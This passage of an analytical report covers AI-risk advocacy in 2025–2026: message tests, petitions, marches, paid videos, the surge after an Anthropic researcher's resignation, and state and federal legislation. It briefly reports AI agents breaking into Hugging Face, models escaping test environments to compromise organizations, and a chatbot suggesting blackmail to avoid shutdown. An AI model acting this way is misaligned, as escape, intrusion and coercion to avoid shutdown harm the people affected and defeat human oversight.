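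Finally, hardly anyone has tested the extinction frame against strong counterarguments. Engagious played its groups a pro-AI script that promised longer lives and abundant food, but they didn't believe it. The industry has better arguments, such as that China would not restrain itself if the United States did. Some of the conservative men worried about this, although most of these men also supported a binding international agreement. A fair test would have an AI company's own lobbyists write the opposing script.

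### Whether the older results still hold

The two rankings that put extinction last came out before the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026 and the warnings that September. Such rankings seem to change quickly. The British participants wrote more about child safety during the week when a scandal over sexualized images made by the chatbot Grok peaked. Trippenbach and colleagues thought global security worries had probably raised their scores for weapons of mass destruction.

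Even the trend before 2026 is uncertain. Trippenbach and colleagues describe concern about losing control of AI as steady, at around 60%. The forum essay, which also cites Seismic, reports that it fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Differences in question wording could explain a gap that large, and campaigns should be wary of anyone who quotes only one of these trends.

Extinction's place at the bottom is probably the finding least likely to last. Trippenbach and colleagues attributed it partly to the lack of a precedent that people could relate to, and there is now at least a partial one. A break-in by AI agents is far less serious than extinction, but it makes it much easier to believe that AI systems could act against their developers' wishes. The second Engagious round and the surge in PauseAI sign-ups in September both suggest that this matters, though people were not randomly assigned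 to hear that month's news.

The advice to be concrete has held up better, because it predicts the change. An account of what the agents did at Hugging Face is concrete, as an account of someone losing a job to AI is. Social Change Lab could repeat its trial with the same texts, plus one about the break-in, to test whether people have become more willing to act on extinction risk in general or only when the message includes an example.

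### The missing test of an AI day or symbol

Nobody seems to have published an experiment on an awareness day, ribbon, clock or other symbol for AI risk. All the tests above vary the content or source of a message about the danger, so they can't show whether an official AI day would make the danger seem more serious or whether people would dismiss it as just another awareness day.

A researcher could use a fairly simple survey experiment to test whether an awareness day trivializes AI risk. Everyone would read the same text about the risk and be asked to sign the same petition. One group would also learn that the petition was for a yearly AI day, and another would see that day in a calendar of other observances. If the people who saw the calendar took the danger less seriously or signed less often, that would be evidence of trivialization. A second request a month later would show whether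 signing for the day had replaced further effort.

If a quarter of people normally sign, as in the British trial, the experiment would need about 3,300 people in each group to detect a difference of 3 percentage points. That is feasible, since researchers recently recruited 14,779 British adults to study whether conversations with AI systems could persuade people to sign real petitions on causes such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare.

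## What AI risk campaigns have done to opinion and policy so far

Since 2023, AI risk campaigners have tried open letters, coalitions, paid videos, marches and a national walkout. Hardly any of these efforts had a comparison group, so the main evidence of their effects is again the order of events and the reasons officials gave for acting.

### Letters, coalitions and paid creators

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies to pause training more powerful systems for six months, but no leading company did. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute collected signatures for a ban on building AI smarter than people until scientists broadly agree it would be safe and the public wants it. Signers included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon,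 a former adviser to President Trump.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has endorsements from organizations as well as individuals, including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Institute for Family Studies (a conservative think tank), the Congress of Christian Leaders, PauseAI and ControlAI, a British campaign group. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* notes that the new allies don't necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears. They could agree because the priorities are broad, such as keeping humans in charge and holding companies accountable. A coalition this wide may help to stop AI risk from becoming one party's cause, but legislators need more specific proposals to vote on.

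Campaigners also pay video creators to reach more people. According to the Inquirer, the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 drew just over 8,000 views in total. One video it paid another creator to make got 1.6 million, and an episode it sponsored of the science show SciShow got 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 such projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month.

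Those figures measure exposure, which creators can raise without explaining the danger any better. Drew Spartz, who runs a channel on AI safety, made a video about an experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did poorly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from deep in the research paper, and then it got 10 million views. Creators who are paid to cover the risk may also doubt it. Hank Green, who made the sponsored SciShow episode, told the Inquirer that he leans toward thinking it's "silly to think AI would kill us".

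Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, a campaign from the fall of 2026, tries to mobilize online creators' audiences. Creators with more than 300 million combined subscribers, counting people once for each channel they follow, ask viewers to sign a call for a global slowdown through international agreements. Signers give a postal code so that the organizers can send each signature to the right representative. One creator signed because of the Hugging Face break-in, another to protect the environment and a third because of misinformation. Their concerns are as varied as those of the crowds at the first Earth Day, but the creators have agreed on one demand.

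### A proposed day, a bell and the marches

The closest thing to an awareness day for AI risk is the proposed *Pause AI Day*, on the first weekend of March. Its author first considered taking over July 16, which some people celebrate as AI Appreciation Day, but preferred a weekend, when more people are free, and March, because most legislatures make their decisions from April onward. The timing makes sense if Kingdon is right about policy windows. The author also hoped that AI companies would shut down for the day to run safety tests. It is unclear whether anyone held an event on the suggested dates, March 7 or 8, 2026. PauseAI's supporters had marched through London only a week before.

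AI campaigners may soon have a symbol too. Grace (2026), in *Memo*, proposed a group called Firebell, whose members would endorse a statement that AI is an emergency and then "make noise" about it. They might ring bells across a city at eight every evening, or wear bell earrings. Like the red ribbon, the symbol has no law or budget attached, since members' main task would be to recruit others. A more promising idea is for members to ring bells outside an AI company's office when it takes a dangerous step, which would tie the symbol to the company's actions rather than to a date.

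Marches have produced the clearest numbers.

| Date (2026) | Event | Reported turnout | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 28 | March past AI companies' London offices | More than 300 | Chief executives should publicly back a pause |
| October 20 | "Freeze AI" walkout at 50 American sites | About two dozen at OpenAI's office, no national total | A freeze, and federal rules |
| November 21 | PauseAI rally in London | Hundreds, or about 1,000 | A moratorium on advanced AI |
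| December 5 | March Against the Machines, London | Hundreds | Regulation and a halt to data center expansion |

The February figure comes from the organizers. PauseAI (2026) called the march the largest protest ever to focus specifically on AI. By the higher count, the November rally was therefore about three times as large as any AI protest held before that year's warnings and break-ins.

The October walkout reached far more places. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national unions had founded its organizer, Irreplaceable, only two months earlier. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) reports rallies across 50 cities and college campuses. If each had drawn two dozen people, as in San Francisco, the total would have been about 1,200. Other sites may have drawn many more, because the San Francisco rally was on a Tuesday outside OpenAI's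 office, which is in an outlying district. But the Tea Party rallies of 2009, for which there is some evidence of an effect on Congress, averaged at least 800 people each at ten times as many sites.

Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* presents the 1982 Central Park rally as a model. The walkout's organizers say Washington and Moscow pulled back from nuclear war after the rally, but the campaigners never got the nuclear freeze they wanted, and the missile treaty came five years later. Organizers who expect a rally to work as quickly as this account suggests will probably be disappointed.

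The December march was mainly about concerns other than extinction. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* lists misinformation, surveillance, copyright, data centers and harm to marginalized groups, and asks for democratic oversight. Press reports emphasized similar concerns. Kumar (2026), in *ఏఐ వద్దంటూ రోడ్డెక్కిన జనం*, a report for Telugu readers in India, describes protesters worried about lost jobs and growing inequality walking from the BBC's offices to Downing Street.

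A lack of money limits all of these groups. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, writes that grassroots advocacy is arguably the most underfunded part of AI safety, given how little time may be left. Gates founded one of the groups behind the October walkout, so the piece is partly an appeal for support. Still, the turnout figures come from a movement that has mostly been small and poor, so they are weak evidence of what a well-funded one could do.

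### What caused the surge of September 2026

Around September 8, Jacob Coxon, who had helped build models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) puts the post at 159 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that he personally thought the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade was above 10%. His reply got 41 million views. PauseAI received tens of thousands of sign-ups within days.

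In the Fortune article *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) asked why this warning spread when so many similar ones had not. Hubinger had been giving such warnings for years, including in a 2022 talk where he guessed that an AI that thought it could kill people would do so. Newton recalls that another safety researcher left Anthropic in distress in February 2026 and drew little attention. The wording can't explain the difference, so something else must have changed between February and September.

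The Hugging Face break-in in July is the obvious explanation for the surge in concern about AI, but it didn't produce the surge by itself. Weeks later, most people in the Engagious groups hadn't heard of it. In other incidents, Anthropic's models had got out of their test environments and compromised at least three organizations. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, argues that earlier warnings had little effect, but that the break-in and OpenAI's striking results in mathematics had since made people more receptive.

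Officials seem to have noticed it before the public did. *AISN #79*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), reported in mid-August, three weeks before Coxon resigned, that members of Congress were demanding urgent action.

Campaigners played a smaller part in starting the surge. Lambert thinks it was opportunistic work with the media, "not a mass political campaign". Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the *Wall Street Journal*, and Lambert suspects that Coxon also asked advocacy groups to help spread the post. A former OpenAI employee who warns about AI happened to appear on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, credited Coxon. He told Foot that the group had grown steadily for three years until "suddenly the message clicks".

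My best guess is that the break-in made the danger believable, Coxon's resignation drew attention to it, and the campaign groups gave concerned people a way to get involved. Groups like PauseAI were ready when the shock came, which theorists of focusing events would consider their most important task. PauseAI could test part of this by publishing its daily sign-up numbers since June. A jump in late July would mean the break-in mattered more by itself than I suggest.

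The surge brought chief executives closer to endorsing a pause, which campaigners had demanded in February. On September 12, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for companies to slow the pace at which they improve their models, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI backed him within days. This was less than the pause campaigners wanted, and nothing suggests that the executives were responding to the 300 marchers. Shortly before Amodei's call, Anthropic researchers had said publicly that the company had no plan to make superintelligence safe.

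Hubinger's estimate also changed as people repeated it. He had written "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. Miller told Foot that researchers believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Care2's *AI Insiders Put the Odds of Human Extinction at 10 Percent*, a petition with 29,455 signatures, gives the date as 2030. If nothing has happened by 2031, campaigners who use the shorter deadline will have to explain themselves, even though Hubinger's forecast would still have five years left.

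### Whether September refutes the message tests

Extinction was the theme least likely to sway people in both the American and British tests. Later, a post about extinction became one of the most widely seen of the year and led many people to join PauseAI's mailing list. The strongest version of the finding, that ordinary people won't respond to talk of extinction, now looks wrong.

The ranking may still be right, because no randomized experiment compared Coxon's post with an equally prominent one about jobs, which might have done even better. The response was also small relative to the audience. Even 50,000 sign-ups would be one for every 3,200 views, although many views came from people who live far from any PauseAI group or who saw the post more than once.

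Coxon's post also differed from the tested messages in its source. Participants in those tests read anonymous text or heard warnings from executives who were still selling the product, whereas Coxon had given up a job at a company about to go public. People reasonably trust a warning more when the speaker sacrifices something to give it. A leaflet doesn't have that credibility on its own, but a campaign can quote Coxon, as Irreplaceable's organizers did on their sign-up page, next to quotations from Amodei and Sam Altman.

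Turnout in London gives the present-harms approach no clear advantage either. PauseAI's November rally for a moratorium drew at least as many people as the December march about data centers, surveillance and jobs, and perhaps more. The two events had different organizers and were two weeks apart, so some people may have had time for only one. But if environmental harm were seven times as mobilizing as extinction, as a literal reading of the British index suggests, we might expect the December crowd to have been visibly larger. However, giving up a Saturday to march takes much more commitment than signing a petition, so the index may not predict turnout.

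### Concern, salience and conflicting polls

Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe a surge of attention to AI risk after Coxon's resignation, though in *AISN #81* they say the risk had soared in "public salience". To show that salience rose, a pollster would have to ask people to rank AI against prices, health care and other issues, both before September and some months after it.

The share of Americans who told the Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, and was 50% in 2025. Most of the rise came as ChatGPT reached the public. Concern was already high by 2023, and it did not rise further over the next two years of open letters and protests. The campaigns may have kept concern from falling, but these figures give little evidence that they increased it.

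Support for strong measures is also high, at least when pollsters suggest them. Team Human's organizers cite a September 2026 poll by the progressive firm Data for Progress, in which 68% backed a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. But agreeing in a poll takes little effort, and respondents can still vote based on other issues. When Gallup asked Americans in 2025 to name the country's most important problem in their own words, hardly anyone mentioned AI.

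Of the two conflicting trends in fear of losing control of AI, one is steady and the other fell 31 points in two years. A real fall of that size is unlikely, because answers to Pew's question moved by only two points between 2023 and 2025. Both trends predate the break-in, so neither is much use for judging current public opinion.

### What legislators did, and why they say they did it

The table lists the main policy results that campaigners on AI have claimed or hoped for, with the reasons that sponsors and officials gave.

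| Result | Stage reached | Stated reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Senate removes a ban on state AI laws, July 2025 | Proposal blocked | States should be able to protect children, artists and consumers |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | Law | A report from experts the governor had asked for advice |
| New York's RAISE Act, December 2025 | Law | Experts' warnings, California's example and federal inaction |
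| British parliamentarians back ControlAI, 2025 | Policy agenda | Danger to national and global security |
| Towns and cities refuse data centers | Decisions about single sites | Water, electricity and noise |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Bill in Congress | Companies losing control, and executives' own admissions |

In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into a large budget bill, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. PauseAI, which had a little over 600 members worldwide at the time, reports that its volunteers and others contacted their senators before the vote. Forty state attorneys general and many Republican governors also opposed the moratorium, and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who led the effort to remove it, was worried about children and her state's musicians. Given the margin, the vote would almost certainly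 have gone the same way without PauseAI.

California's law followed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that drew more public campaigning. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm and let the state sue them. Actors, scientists and advocacy groups publicly campaigned for it, and much of the industry campaigned against it. The legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and then asked a group of academics for advice. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, drew on their report for SB 53, and Newsom cited the report when he signed the bill. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who report dangers.

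The public fight over the first bill ended in a veto, and a year later SB 53, a weaker bill supported by an expert report, became law. The first bill may have helped the second by making it look moderate, a version of the radical flank effect. Advocacy groups also sponsored SB 53, so organized campaigners, though not marchers, deserve part of the credit.

In New York, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the RAISE Act, which has similar aims. Prominent scientists including Hinton supported it. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law, then signed it. She described it as building on California's example while the federal government lagged behind. Both governors signed well before the break-in and the surge of September 2026, so neither event can explain these laws.

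In Britain, ControlAI won parliamentary support mostly through private meetings. Its staff wrote to members of Parliament and peers, briefed them on the danger and asked them to back a statement calling for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. The Labour Party had promised such rules before the 2024 election. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians had backed the statement. One staff member, who had briefed over 70 parliamentarians, found that few knew much about the subject. When legislators know little about an issue, an hour spent briefing them is probably more useful than an hour of protest. But this support had not yet produced the promised rules, and campaigners were still marching to demand regulation a year later.

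In August 2025, PauseAI UK collected the signatures of more than 60 politicians for an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments by not giving the British government's AI Security Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. Several signers later spoke in a parliamentary debate that the group helped to organize. PauseAI UK points out that Google gave the institute early access to its next model, Gemini 3 Pro, a couple of months after the letter. This is the best example of a company meeting a small, specific demand, but the timing is the only evidence that the letter influenced Google, which may have planned to give the institute access anyway.

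Campaigners against data centers have had the most tangible victories. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition, counted $18 billion of American projects that opponents helped block and $46 billion that they helped delay in the two years to March 2025. In August 2025, residents worried about water and electricity in the desert packed public meetings in Tucson, Arizona, over a huge proposed center, and the city council voted unanimously against it. The developer kept pursuing the site without the city's help.

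These victories do little to slow the development of advanced AI, because a company that can't build in one county can usually build in another. Refusals would slow it only if they became common enough to limit the total supply of computing power.

The proposal in Washington closest to the campaigners' demands is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on about September 3, 2026, before Coxon resigned. They want to ban superintelligence, temporarily pause advanced AI development and seek international agreements to do the same. Sanders said there was a frightening story about companies losing control "nearly every day", and that the companies' leaders admitted they did not fully understand the technology. He was evidently moved by the incidents and by insiders. Campaigners had reached him too, since he had made a viral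 video about superhuman AI with Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic engineer who runs a group that studies AI evading human control.

Republicans also responded to the break-in. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into it on September 10 and called OpenAI's conduct "reckless", as Newton reports. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, reacted more to the warnings, urging people on September 9 to read about what he called a race to build "a death machine". Such investigations and statements put an issue on the policy agenda but do not commit anyone to a vote.

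Congress had passed no law on the safety of frontier models by December 2026. The Care2 petitioners complained that President Trump had said he had no concerns about extinction and that House Speaker Mike Johnson didn't want to rush. Several proposals were pending, but any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Organizers therefore have a predictable date by which to find sponsors and finish a text.

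The laws owe most to a few persistent legislators, expert advice and professional advocates. The incidents and insiders' warnings of 2026 prompted federal politicians to hold inquiries and introduce bills. Mass campaigning has so far had a clear effect only on data centers, where the campaigns are local and mostly about issues other than AI risk.

### Ridicule, charges of hype and industry money

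Some of the ridicule comes from people who also want to restrain AI companies. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) describes asking at a book talk why campaigners on AI extinction risk and opponents of data centers have so little to do with each other. The audience laughed at the question. The speaker, the technology critic Paris Marx, has called apocalypse scenarios a "science fictional storyline" that makes AI products sound more powerful and draws attention away from ordinary harms.

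Other writers make charges similar to Marx's. Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry has imposed the story of extinction on everyone else. Messer (2026) makes the charge from the opposite side in *The death of humanity*, which expects AI to bring the most magical age in history. Messer thinks that everyone who tells the extinction story is selling something.

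Campaigners reply that the fear is sincere. Miller told Foot that he understood why people might suspect a marketing stunt and wished it were a hoax. Some outsiders who don't share the fear also believe it is sincere. Lambert, for example, thinks the chance of complete extinction is too low to be worth discussing, but is sure that Coxon acted in good faith and that many employees hold similar views.

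A better answer to skeptics who call the warnings marketing is that campaigners have attacked the company whose staff gave the warning. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the MisAnthropic Statement, which the Center for AI Safety published the day before Anthropic sold shares to the public. More than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, signed this criticism of the risks Anthropic is taking. They were not trying to help the company sell a product. Yet Anthropic then raised more than $81 billion, the largest sum in any such sale, two months after one of its own researchers put the odds of extinction above 10%. Skeptics can fairly point out that the warnings, though they may be honest, clearly didn't frighten investors away.

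The charge of regulatory capture is that safety rules would help Anthropic by burdening its competitors. *Super PACs*, American political groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections, have made this case with money from OpenAI, Meta and allies of President Trump. They point out that Anthropic's early investors include Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, who have also funded much of AI safety. In February 2026 the company gave $20 million to a political group that supports regulation. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told the Inquirer that advocates aren't raising the alarm to help the companies, but conceded that many advocates may be too cozy with the companies to propose anything that would really hurt them.

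Public concern about AI appears to have risen before most of the money for videos arrived, according to Pew's figures. This timing suggests that David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, overstates the campaigners' influence when he blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of the technology.

Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home earlier in 2026, and Chris Lehane of OpenAI was among those who blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". An online account in the name of the alleged attacker had discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One person's act is weak evidence about a movement whose marches have been lawful, but Wasow's work on 1960s protests suggests that violence could lose the cause votes, which talk of extinction has not done.

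The industry's election spending has been less effective than campaigners feared. The super PAC Leading the Future launched in 2025 to discourage politicians from regulating AI, with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). Its first target was Bores, the sponsor of New York's law, when he ran for Congress. Three weeks before the 2026 midterms, the PAC reported no new donations for the previous quarter, while groups that favor safety rules had become a major source of money. Hashim and Irwin attribute the PAC's trouble to voters who want regulation. If they are right, high public concern has some political value even when few voters treat AI as a priority, because it makes opposition to regulation awkward to advertise.

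Critics laughed, wrote columns and spent money, but no poll shows a backlash in which people who encountered the campaign became less worried about AI or less willing to regulate it. The polls aren't designed to detect such an effect, so they could easily have missed a small one.

Ordinary voters had not divided by party on how worried they were about AI either, at least up to 2025. Pew found that year that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited. They differed more on government, with 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusting the United States to regulate AI well, though that gap may have had more to do with who was president. Politicians are further apart. Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit that works on fairness and accountability in AI, told the Inquirer that heavy funding of the opposing camps had polarized the field, so that policymakers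 now either embrace AI safety or, like the Trump administration, push back. Politicians also divided before their voters did on climate change, which makes Hawley's investigation and the conservative signatories of the Pro-Human declaration more valuable to the cause than another thousand people in London.
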